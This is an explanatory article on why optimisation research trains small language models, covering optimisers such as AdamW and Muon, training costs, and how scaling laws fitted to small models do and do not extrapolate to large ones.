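# Small language models as testbeds for optimisation research: scaling laws, what transfers to larger models, and what does not

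## Why optimisation research uses small language models

Optimisation research studies how to adjust a neural network's weights so that its errors shrink quickly and cheaply. Better methods can save a lot of money on large language models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) puts pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, at more than 95 per cent of the training cost of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024. Few groups can afford to test ideas at that scale, so researchers test them on small language models, with a few million to about a billion parameters (adjustable weights), and then argue that the results carry over to larger models.

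### Text, tokens and the loss

Before training, a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. A typical vocabulary has between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens. Nearly all of these experiments use a decoder-only transformer, the design behind the GPT series. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets every position draw information from earlier positions but not later ones, and a feed-forward step then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the network assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next at each position. Because no position receives information from later text, a passage of 4,096 tokens yields about 4,096 predictions in one pass. Almost all the parameters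 are in the matrices of the attention and feed-forward steps.

The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave equal probability to each of 128,000 tokens would have a loss of ln 128,000, about 11.8. A loss of 3.26 means that the geometric mean of p is about 1 in 26. Researchers call the loss on held-out text the validation loss.

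The text comes mostly from the web. Google researchers built C4 in 2019 from one month of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and researchers still use it for validation. OpenWebText reconstructs the private dataset OpenAI used to train GPT-2. It has roughly nine billion tokens, which suits models of up to a few hundred million parameters. FineWeb, which Hugging Face released in 2024, has about 15 trillion tokens, far more than any small model needs. Training and validation text can come from different sources. Wen and colleagues trained on a mixture of web pages (3.8 trillion tokens), program code (0.25 trillion) and mathematics (55 billion), and measured validation loss on the English part of C4.

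### One training run

The smallest model in that study has 130 million parameters in 32 layers. Its weights start out random, and its loss starts near 11.8. Each training step runs a batch of 128 passages of 4,096 tokens, about half a million tokens in total, through the network and computes the loss. The program then works backwards through the network to find the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. The optimiser uses the gradient to update the weights. In their basic setting, Wen and colleagues trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and co-workers at DeepMind judged this ratio the best use of compute in 2022, and it is named after their model, Chinchilla. For 130 million parameters, it gives 2.6 billion tokens, or roughly 5,000 steps.

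The researcher sets the hyperparameters before the run starts. The most important is the learning rate, written η, which scales every update. If it is too low, the model has learned little by the time the tokens run out, and if it is too high, the loss fluctuates or diverges. The learning rate follows a schedule that begins with a warmup, which lasted 2,000 steps in the best AdamW run of this example. During the warmup it rises from near zero, because early gradients are erratic and the optimiser's running averages are based on few of them. In this run it peaked at 0.008 and then decayed to zero, which lets the weights settle in the last steps. Weight decay, written λ, moves every weight slightly towards zero at each step, by 0.08 per cent when λ = 0.1 and the learning rate is at its peak.

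Batch size determines how many tokens contribute to each gradient. For the same number of tokens, a small batch gives more steps with noisier gradients, while a large batch is easier to spread over many chips. Batch size also interacts with the learning rate η, and *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from NVIDIA, derives the usual rule of thumb for adjusting them together. The variance of a gradient falls as 1/B when the batch size B grows, so the random part of an update has a variance proportional to η²/B. Keeping that variance constant when the batch size quadruples requires doubling the learning rate. The derivation holds for plain gradient descent, without AdamW's rescaling, and the result is a starting guess for tuning.

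In one run, Wen and colleagues started with a warmup of 1,000 steps and a batch of 256 sequences, and reached a validation loss of 3.298. Doubling the warmup lowered the loss to 3.282, and then halving the batch lowered it to 3.263. Loosening the gradient clipping threshold made no further difference. The total improvement of 0.035 means that the model gives the correct token about 3.6 per cent more probability. Tuning errors of this size are enough to reverse the ranking of two optimisers.

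### AdamW, Muon and their relatives

AdamW treats every weight separately. For a weight w with gradient g it keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the root of the second:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η·m / (√v + ε) − ηλw

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients fade from the averages; the run above used 0.9 and 0.98. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and practical implementations also correct m and v for starting at zero. The ratio m/√v stays close to 1 or −1 if a weight's gradient keeps the same sign and size, however large or small, and near 0 if the gradient keeps changing sign. AdamW therefore suits each weight's step to that weight's own history, but it does not use the weights' arrangement in a matrix.

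Muon, a matrix-preconditioned optimiser, works on the matrix as a whole. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, introduced it after it had set records in a competition to train small models quickly. For a weight matrix W with gradient G it first accumulates momentum and scales it by its Frobenius norm, the root of the sum of its squared entries:

M ← μM + G

X ← M / ‖M‖

It then repeats one polynomial formula five times, the Newton–Schulz iteration, and takes the result as the update:

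X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

W ← W − ηX

The usual constants are a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. They control how the iteration changes a matrix's singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches different directions. Any matrix M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold the directions and Σ the singular values. Orthogonalising M keeps the directions and sets every singular value to 1, which gives UVᵀ. Among matrices whose largest singular value is 1, UVᵀ lines up best with the momentum. Computing U, Σ and V directly is slow on graphics processors, but they multiply matrices very fast, so the iteration uses matrix products instead. The product (XXᵀ)X has the same directions as X, with each singular value cubed, so each pass replaces every singular value σ by aσ + bσ³ + cσ⁵ and leaves the directions unchanged.

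The momentum matrix M with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) stretches the direction (1, 1) by 3 and the direction (1, −1) by 1. On its first step, AdamW divides each entry by its own magnitude, so every entry becomes 1. The resulting matrix has singular values 2 and 0, so in this example the update loses the weaker direction. Exact orthogonalisation turns M into the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose singular values are both 1. Muon's approximation starts by dividing M by ‖M‖ = √10, and the five passes then change the singular values as follows.

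| Direction | After scaling | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the stronger | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.68 | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| (1, −1), the weaker | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 0.68 | 1.13 |

The values vary in a band around 1 without settling there, and the direction that began three times weaker ends up somewhat stronger. The constants sacrifice accuracy to make very small singular values grow faster. Each pass multiplies these values by about 3.4, so a value of 0.001 reaches about 0.47 after five passes. Khona and colleagues describe the benefit as reducing the dominance of the large singular directions, so that the update no longer consists mostly of the few directions in which the gradient is large.

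Like most users of Muon, Wen and colleagues applied it only to the matrices inside the network, not to the embedding (the table that turns tokens into vectors) or the output layer. For a square matrix of width n, five passes of the orthogonalisation take about 30n³ operations, while the forward and backward passes take about 6n²B for a batch of B tokens. The ratio is 5n/B, or about half a per cent for a width of 512 and a batch of half a million tokens. The overhead is larger in practice, and *Gram Newton-Schulz*, a post about a faster version of the iteration, stresses that the time for each Muon step grows rapidly with model size. Wen and colleagues compare optimisers by tokens used instead of hours spent, citing earlier work that kept the overhead of matrix-preconditioned optimisers below 10 per cent.

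Shampoo, an older related optimiser, keeps two running averages for each weight matrix, L of GGᵀ and R of GᵀG, which record how the rows and columns of the gradient G vary together. Its update is L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4). *SOAP* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) keeps both matrices but uses them only to find a rotated set of coordinates, runs Adam in those coordinates and rotates the result back. Without the averaging, Shampoo's update reduces to UVᵀ. Muon approximates this matrix without storing L and R, which saves memory.

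### Why language models, and why small ones

How well an optimiser works depends on the pattern of the gradients, which depends on the architecture, the loss function and the data. A transformer with 30 million parameters contains the same kinds of matrices, connected in the same way, as one with 300 billion, and it trains on the same sort of web text with the same cross-entropy loss. However, many of the largest current models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks. A small model without experts does not reproduce the resulting uneven split of the batch. Khona and colleagues calculate that with 8 of 256 experts active, each expert receives about 3 per cent of the batch, while the shared layers receive all of it.

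Each run yields a single number, the validation loss, which makes two optimisers easy to compare. When the training data are fixed, a lower loss goes with greater ability, so researchers do not need to run a set of benchmarks after each experiment. The loss is also sensitive to small differences, because every token of the validation text contributes to it. While tuning, Wen and colleagues accepted a new setting only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, a difference that a multiple-choice test could hardly detect. They also found that training and validation loss followed roughly the same trend for all the optimisers they tried, so a lower loss in these experiments reflects faster learning and has little to do with differences in overfitting.

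Image classifiers, for years the standard test for new optimisers, take even less compute to train. Jordan and colleagues report that Muon cut the record time for reaching 94 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one A100 graphics processor. Muon went on to do well on text, so such results can carry over. But a classifier trains on the same 50,000 pictures many times, and good and bad runs differ largely in how well the classifier handles new pictures. Pretraining on web text passes over most of the data once. The preferred optimisers also differ. Gradient descent with momentum remained competitive with Adam on convolutional image networks for years, but hardly anyone uses it to pretrain transformers on text.

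In a broad comparison in 2021, Schmidt and co-workers found that the best optimiser depends on the problem, and that unequal tuning accounts for most of the claimed speedups. Mixed benchmarks have worked better as a first filter. Shampoo came first in AlgoPerf, which times optimisers on a varied set of tasks, and Vyas and colleagues credit it with a 28 per cent cut in running time. This is good evidence that matrix preconditioning can speed up training, but it doesn't show how much time it would save on a language model.

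Models with encoders, such as BERT and T5, are closer to GPT-style models but are trained on a different loss. BERT, which Google published in 2018, reads a passage in both directions and predicts hidden words, about 15 per cent of the total, so most positions yield no training signal. T5 pairs an encoder with a decoder and fills in missing spans. Neither loss is comparable with the next-token loss of a GPT-style model, and since about 2020 most of the money has gone into decoder-only models. Kaddour and co-workers compared optimisers on BERT-like and T5-like models in 2023 and found that a well-tuned AdamW remained competitive and that rankings could change while the learning rate decayed. Wen and colleagues saw the same changes in decoder-only models. Researchers learned from the encoder experiments how to compare optimisers fairly, but they had to train next-token models to measure any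 gain on next-token prediction.

### What a run costs

Training a dense transformer takes about 6 × parameters × tokens floating-point operations. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token in the forward pass, and the backward pass requires roughly twice as many operations. If the number of tokens stays at 20 per parameter, training a model with p parameters takes about 120p² operations, so a model twice as large needs four times as much compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation to compare a run at one billion parameters with runs at smaller sizes. The token and operation counts in the table come from the same formula at 20 tokens per parameter.

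| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Runs for the price of one 1B run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 84 million | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 65,536 |
| 34 million | 670 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1,024 |
| 134 million | 2.7 billion | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 64 |
| 1 billion | 21 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 1 |

The numbers in the last column are powers of two because the sizes are rounded powers of two. 134 million stands for 2²⁷ and one billion for 2³⁰.

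Denain and Wu (2026) estimate training costs in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. They assume a processor that costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, of which pretraining achieves 15 to 35 per cent. On those assumptions, the run at one billion parameters takes about 110 to 260 hours on one processor and costs about $170 to $780. The run at 134 million takes two to four hours and costs a few dollars. At 4 million parameters the formula gives well under a minute, which is too low because a tiny model leaves most of the processor idle. Lourie and colleagues put the time at under an hour on one processor, which is short enough for a university laboratory to repeat the run hundreds of times. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4o took between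 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations, about the same as 70,000 to 360,000 runs at one billion parameters.

The quadratic rule also affects how experimenters divide their compute. To study where the normalisation layers of a transformer should go, Lourie and colleagues sampled 639 configurations at 4 million parameters, 640 at 34 million and 256 at 134 million. Together, these 1,535 runs used about as much compute as 4.6 runs at one billion parameters. The 256 largest used the equivalent of 4 of those 4.6 runs, and the 639 smallest used about a hundredth of one. Extra tuning on the smallest models therefore adds very little compute, while each step up in size adds much more. Compute also grows in proportion to the number of tokens per parameter. The longest runs of Wen and colleagues, which trained 1.2 billion parameters on 193 billion tokens, each used about ten times as much compute as the one-billion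 run in the table.

### How much compute goes to experiments

Developers of the largest models spend far more on experiments than on the final training runs of the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which the final runs of released models took roughly a tenth. Denain and Wu extended the calculation to two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, using the spending disclosed in their stock-market listing documents.

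| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share taken by final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Each share is one uncertain number divided by another. The OpenAI total comes from documents shown to investors in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection. Part of it was research compute that the company spread over "multiple years", which Epoch AI assumed to mean two. Epoch AI also guessed that GPT-4.5's final run used 40,000 to 100,000 processors for 90 to 165 days. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which by a rough estimate took about 40 per cent of the company's training compute. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to about 12 per cent, which Denain and Wu regard as a lower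 bound. Even if the estimates were off by a factor of two, final runs would still be the smaller part of the total at all three companies.

The remainder includes synthetic data, basic research, unreleased models and experiments at various scales. The shares measure spending, and experiments use processors less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail and machines sit idle between them. Final runs therefore probably account for a somewhat larger share of the computation than of the spending.

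Later figures fit this pattern. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, although the final run of GPT-5 used less compute than that of GPT-4.5. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, mostly on research and development. None of these accounts separates spending on thousand-run sweeps of tiny models from spending on nearly full-size rehearsals of the final run. By the quadratic rule, the rehearsals will take most of the money even where the small runs vastly outnumber them.

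## Scaling laws fitted to small models

A small training run can stand in for a large one only if some rule connects their losses. The usual rule is a scaling law, a formula fitted to models of several sizes and then extended to sizes that have not been trained. The two best-known laws gave conflicting advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data. Researchers later traced most of the conflict to how the small models were trained and how their parameters were counted.

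### The formula and the effect of more compute

Most studies use the form that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues popularised in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even if N and D were infinite. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of text, the uncertainty about the next token that no predictor could remove. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training. The sum of these two terms, L − E, is the reducible loss. A and B set the size of the terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

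Training compute is C = 6ND, so with a fixed budget a larger model gets fewer tokens. Substituting D = C/(6N) and setting the derivative of L with respect to N to zero gives the condition for the best split:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, one per cent more parameters would lower the loss as much as one per cent more tokens. Solving for N and D gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

With this N, the term A/N^α becomes a constant times C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The token term stays in fixed proportion to it, so the whole reducible loss shrinks at the same rate:

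L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants to more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which makes the exponent 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, about 0.154. Doubling the compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−0.154), about 0.90. For one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the formula (with α and β before rounding) gives a loss of 2.53, of which 0.84 is reducible. The first doubling of compute removes about 0.085, and the next removes about 0.077. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute.

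Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to 240 of these runs, whose losses they recovered from the colours of a published plot. They found that the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best constants, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed. The corrected fit has E = 1.82, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Its exponent is 0.178, so each doubling of compute lowers the reducible loss by 11.6 per cent instead of 10. From the same starting point, the first doubling lowers the loss by 0.083, almost exactly as much as in the original fit. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected fit gives about 20, which removes the contradiction.

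### Why the first two laws disagreed

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues fitted the first influential laws in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They concluded that, for an amount of compute C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice, and GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) estimated the exponent for model size by three methods and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. By these estimates, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about three times as large on about three times as many tokens. Hoffmann's team tested this by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion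 tokens. This took about the same compute as Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every evaluation.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate schedule caused the gap. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model and taken the losses for shorter runs from partway through it, when the learning rate was still high. This makes short runs look worse than they would with a schedule of their own length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found that the schedule accounts for little of the gap. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, reproduced the 2020 result and then changed one choice after another. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a web-text dataset.

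| Set-up, each row adding to the one above | Exponent of model size in compute | Best tokens per parameter, over all budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Counting the output layer's computation | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup in proportion to model size | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size, learning rate and β₂ tuned by size, without the decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

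The output layer has one row for every token in the vocabulary, so it makes up a large part of a small model. Leaving it out of the compute count underestimates the total by about 10 per cent in the larger models and about 90 per cent in the smallest. The fixed warmup of 3,000 steps used 1.57 billion tokens, and some small models reached their best use of compute before it ended. With a fixed batch of about half a million tokens, the smallest models trained for only a few hundred steps at their best budget. All of these distortions shrink as models grow, so they changed the slope of the fitted trend and gave the wrong exponent.

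Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute the difference between the two laws mainly to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which by Pearce and Song's formula are half of the total in a model with 10 million other parameters. Pearce and Song used the law of Hoffmann and colleagues to generate artificial loss curves for models between 790 and 1.58 billion parameters, then counted parameters as Kaplan and colleagues had. The exponent came out at 0.74 with the published constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones. They also trained five real models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got 0.49 when they counted everything and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. In the experiments of Porian and colleagues, correcting the count closes only about 0.13 of a gap of 0.34. The two results are compatible,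 because embeddings make up most of the parameters in models as small as Pearce and Song's, and Pearce and Song had tuned the learning rate for each size. But Porian and colleagues' larger set of experiments shows that counting alone does not explain the whole gap.

These episodes damaged the reputation of laws fitted to small models. *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (Ivgi, Carmon and Berant, 2022) had already looked for scaling laws in language-understanding tasks, starting from models with only 10,000 parameters. It found them in some tasks, but only after careful tuning and repeated runs, which used up part of the compute saved by working with small models. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) reviewed more than 50 papers in *(Mis)Fitting* and found that many left out details needed to repeat the fit. They also varied the fitting choices on existing checkpoints and their own models,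 and showed that reasonable choices can lead to different conclusions. According to Lourie and colleagues, the survey also found that laws based on models of 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable.

### How much tuning a small model needs

Lourie and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, disagree with that last conclusion. They fitted the law to models with about 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, used models with 67 and 134 million to choose between methods, and kept those with 268 million for the final test. All were decoder-only transformers trained with AdamW on 32 tokens per parameter of educational web text.

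At each size they drew configurations at random, varying the batch size, the peak learning rate, AdamW's two averaging constants, the warmup length, the weight decay and a constant in the encoding of token positions. The ranges were wide, with the peak learning rate running from 0.00001 to 0.1. They ran between 826 and 934 configurations at each of the four fitting sizes, 128 at each of the two validation sizes and 64 at the test size. They saved eight checkpoints from each run and continued training briefly from each checkpoint with a falling learning rate, so one run gave losses at eight token budgets. They dropped the two shortest budgets, which fitted the formula poorly, and fitted it to the best loss at each of the others. Since compute grows with the square of model size, the 3,494 fitting runs used about as much compute as 1.2 runs at one billion parameters. The 320 runs that checked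 the law used about as much as 6.5 such runs.

The researchers then repeated the fit with fewer configurations. With 4 configurations per size, no law was visible. With 16, the points were still too scattered for a reliable estimate. With 64, a clear law appeared, but it predicted larger models poorly. The law was accurate only with 256. By the same rule for estimating compute, 256 configurations at each of the four sizes use a third of the compute of one run at one billion parameters.

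Other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all produced a reasonable law. Choosing the best configuration separately for each token budget halved the squared error at 268 million parameters, and learning-rate decay cut it by 98 per cent. Forcing α and β to be equal helped slightly at the test size and hurt at the validation sizes. The large benefit of decay is consistent with the work of Porian and colleagues, who studied how to split compute between parameters and tokens. Decay hardly changed that split but substantially lowered the loss, so a law that predicts the loss itself depends on it.

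Small models need more configurations because they are more sensitive to their settings. Lourie and colleagues found that the share of random configurations within 0.1 bits per character of the best attainable loss rose from 7.9 per cent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 per cent at 134 million. The chance that 16 random tries all miss is therefore (1 − 0.079)^16, or about 27 per cent, at the smaller size and (1 − 0.281)^16, or about 0.5 per cent, at the larger. The smaller model needs 64 tries to reduce that chance to 0.5 per cent. A study that gives every size 16 tries will often record too high a loss for its smallest models and nearly the right loss for its largest, which bends the trend much as the fixed warmup did.

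The margin of 0.1 bits per character is generous. An English token averages between four and five characters, so the margin is roughly 0.3 in per-token loss. Wen and colleagues gained only 0.035 from tuning the warmup and batch size. Comparing optimisers requires settings within a few hundredths of the best loss, and far fewer than 7.9 per cent of random configurations are that good.

### The effective number of hyperparameters

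How much rarer they are depends on the shape of the loss around the best settings. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, found that this region looks like a quadratic bowl plus normally distributed noise. The bowl is steep in a few directions and almost flat in the rest. They call the number of steep directions the effective number of hyperparameters, γ. For instance, if quadrupling the batch size and doubling the learning rate together leave the loss unchanged, the two settings count as one.

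In such a bowl, the configurations within a distance δ of the best loss fill an ellipsoid whose width in each steep direction grows as √δ. Their share of the search space therefore grows as δ^(γ/2). The best of M random runs typically lies where this share is about 1/M, so its expected distance from the best attainable loss shrinks as

error ∝ M^(−2/γ)

Doubling the number of runs cuts the error to a quarter when γ = 1 and to half when γ = 2. When γ = 3, halving the error takes 2.8 times as many runs. Lourie and colleagues calculate that 100 runs at γ = 2 come as close to the best loss as about 14 runs at γ = 1 or about 860 at γ = 3.

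They estimated γ at each size from the distribution of losses in the random search, and found that it fell towards one as the models grew. Their calculations use γ = 2 for the small sizes and γ = 1 for the larger ones. With these values, a margin ten times narrower, about 0.03 per token, would cut the share of good configurations at 4 million parameters tenfold, to about 0.8 per cent, and all 16 tries would miss 88 per cent of the time. At 134 million parameters, the share would fall by a factor of √10, to about 9 per cent, and all 16 tries would miss about 22 per cent of the time.

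The estimates have weak points. The fitting program did not allow γ to fall below one, so an estimate of one is the lowest it could return. The error rule ignores seed noise, but with noise the best of many runs is partly the luckiest, and its score can fall below the true optimum. All the runs used AdamW over one set of ranges, and Lourie and colleagues note that parameterising the model differently might change the pattern. They also tried to find a single formula for how the whole bowl changes with size, but no version worked consistently. At 268 million parameters, the squared error of the best version was more than 300 times that of the scaling law for the best configurations. They therefore tune every size separately. The fading sensitivity may also explain why several rules for carrying settings to larger models all work reasonably well.

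### Why extrapolation ends in the irreducible loss

The test at 268 million parameters extrapolates to eight times the size of the largest fitted model. A researcher choosing an optimiser for a model with a hundred billion parameters has to extrapolate to thousands of times the size of the largest fitted model, and small errors grow as the extrapolation gets longer.

If E were known, fitting the law to a series of sizes would mean fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the reducible loss, and each prediction would be a weighted sum of the measured points. For four equally spaced sizes and a target one step beyond the largest, Lourie and colleagues calculate weights of −½, 0, ½ and 1, from smallest to largest, so an error at the largest size carries over in full to the prediction. For their fitting sizes of 4 to 34 million parameters and a target of one billion, five doublings beyond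 the largest, the same formula gives weights of −1.7, −0.4, 0.9 and 2.2. A one per cent error in the reducible loss at 34 million therefore becomes a 2.2 per cent error at one billion.

In practice E is unknown, and it is hard to estimate from small models because their loss is still far above it. A law with a low E and slowly shrinking terms can match the same points as one with a high E and quickly shrinking terms. The original and corrected fits to the runs of Hoffmann and colleagues show this problem at a larger scale. The last two rows of the table come from putting each fit's constants into the formula.

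| | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Loss at 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Loss at 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.79 | 1.88 |

The two laws agree at a billion parameters and differ by 0.08 at a trillion, more than twice what Wen and colleagues gained from tuning. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of E in the corrected fit at 0.03, even though it uses 240 models with up to 16 billion parameters. Fits to small models alone are much less precise. Lourie and colleagues drew several independent samples of 128 runs at each fitting size and fitted a law to each sample. The laws agreed near the data, but their estimates of E varied widely. As N and D grow, both reducible terms vanish and each law's prediction approaches its E. A comparison of two architectures or optimisers far beyond the fitted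 sizes therefore depends on noisy estimates of E, and the one with the lower estimate looks better even if the difference is due to sampling.

A better formula improves extrapolation only to a limited extent. *Skaling* (2026) tests an alternative to the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. On one large set of models, both formulas had an R² (the share of variation that a fit explains) above 0.99, but the alternative reduced the error of extrapolating in model size from 1.48 to 0.47. In the farthest extrapolation tested on the same models, the errors were almost equal, at 2.46 and 2.32. A high R² is therefore weak evidence that a scaling law will hold at sizes nobody has trained.

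### A test case with a known answer

Lourie and colleagues tested their method on where to put the normalisation layers in a transformer. These layers rescale each vector to a standard size, which keeps the numbers in a deep network from growing or vanishing. Each attention or feed-forward step adds its output to its input. The original 2017 transformer normalised after this addition (post-norm). In 2018 Baevski and Auli moved the normalisation to the input of each step (pre-norm). A 2019 study found pre-norm better in most settings, but post-norm better for translation with plentiful data. Xiong and co-workers settled the question in 2020 with a theoretical analysis showing that pre-norm gives better gradients at the start of training. The advantage is largest in deep models, which take a lot of compute to test.

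The new experiment used 128 pre-norm configurations at each of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. Post-norm was harder to tune, so it got 511 configurations at 4 million, 512 at 34 million and 128 at 134 million. The researchers varied the network's shape as well as the training settings, fitted laws on the two smaller sizes and checked them on the largest. They ran four diagnostics before comparing the two designs.

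They first checked how thorough the search was. If random search came close to the best settings, the best losses should follow the distribution that the quadratic bowl implies. Pre-norm models showed this pattern readily. At 134 million parameters, it held for the best half of the fully trained pre-norm runs but only the best tenth of the post-norm runs.

They also tested whether larger models were easier to tune. As the models grew, pre-norm losses formed a distinct peak near the best value. Post-norm improved only slightly, and many of its runs stayed in a second cluster with a higher loss.

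They then plotted accuracy on several multiple-choice tasks against pretraining loss, to check that models with lower loss were still more capable. Runs from both designs fell on the same curve, so the same loss went with the same accuracy in either design.

The last diagnostic was how well each law predicted the losses at 134 million parameters. The pre-norm law did very well. The post-norm law did only moderately well, probably because the search had still not found the best settings.

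Pre-norm had lower loss for the same compute across the sizes that Lourie and colleagues trained. Beyond those sizes, the predicted winner depends on how the irreducible loss, E, is fitted. If each design has its own E, the post-norm curve eventually drops below the pre-norm curve, but if they share one E, pre-norm stays ahead and its lead grows with compute. If E is the entropy of the text, sharing it is correct, because both designs trained on the same text and moving a layer cannot change how predictable that text is. However, a fitted E also absorbs any mismatch between the formula and the real losses, and that mismatch may differ between designs. The law also fits post-norm less well, which makes post-norm's separate E less reliable than pre-norm's. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because it led where the laws are most reliable and was easier to tune throughout. Researchers face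 the same choice about E when they fit a separate law to each optimiser.

The researchers recovered the accepted answer with little compute, but they knew it beforehand. Without it, they might have found it harder to choose between the two extrapolations. A stronger test would be to predict the outcome of an open question and then train the large models to check the prediction.

### Which small models to train

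To study how to fit scaling laws, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected the losses of 485 models that others had pretrained. The models came from more than 40 families, such as Pythia, OPT and OLMo. Models in a family share an architecture and training data but differ in size and number of training tokens. They fitted more than 1,000 laws, each time leaving out the largest model in the family and predicting its loss from the others. Assuming that the largest model would do no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18 per cent, so a law is useful only if its error is lower.

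Their first recommendation is to include checkpoints from the middle of each run, which predicted the target much better than final losses alone, but to exclude the start of training, where the loss is unstable. For OPT and Pythia, dropping the first 10 billion tokens reduced the error from more than 15 per cent to between 4 and 10 per cent. This threshold is too high for the smallest models, because a model with 134 million parameters trains on only 2.7 billion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio. Lourie and colleagues had the same problem with early checkpoints and dropped the first quarter of each run instead.

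Choshen and colleagues recommend fitting a scaling law to at least five models. Larger models, which are closer in size to the target, usually give better predictions, but the benefit varies, and a single unusual model can spoil a fit. Adding the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters made some predictions worse, and this could not be foreseen from the smaller models' losses. Several small models can therefore be more useful than one large model. They also prefer to vary seed and size together instead of repeating one size with several seeds, because each run then adds information about both.

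How far a scaling law can extrapolate varies between model families. In Pythia, predictions were still reliable for a model 34 times larger. In OPT, where researchers borrowed the constants for model size from another family, predictions for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 37 per cent when extrapolated from 8.7 billion parameters, 25 per cent from 13 billion and 15 per cent from 30 billion. Using the same shortcut, researchers predicted OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model from checkpoints of a single 1-billion-parameter model with an error below 1 per cent. Some of these differences may reflect uneven tuning, since the developers of each public model chose its settings.

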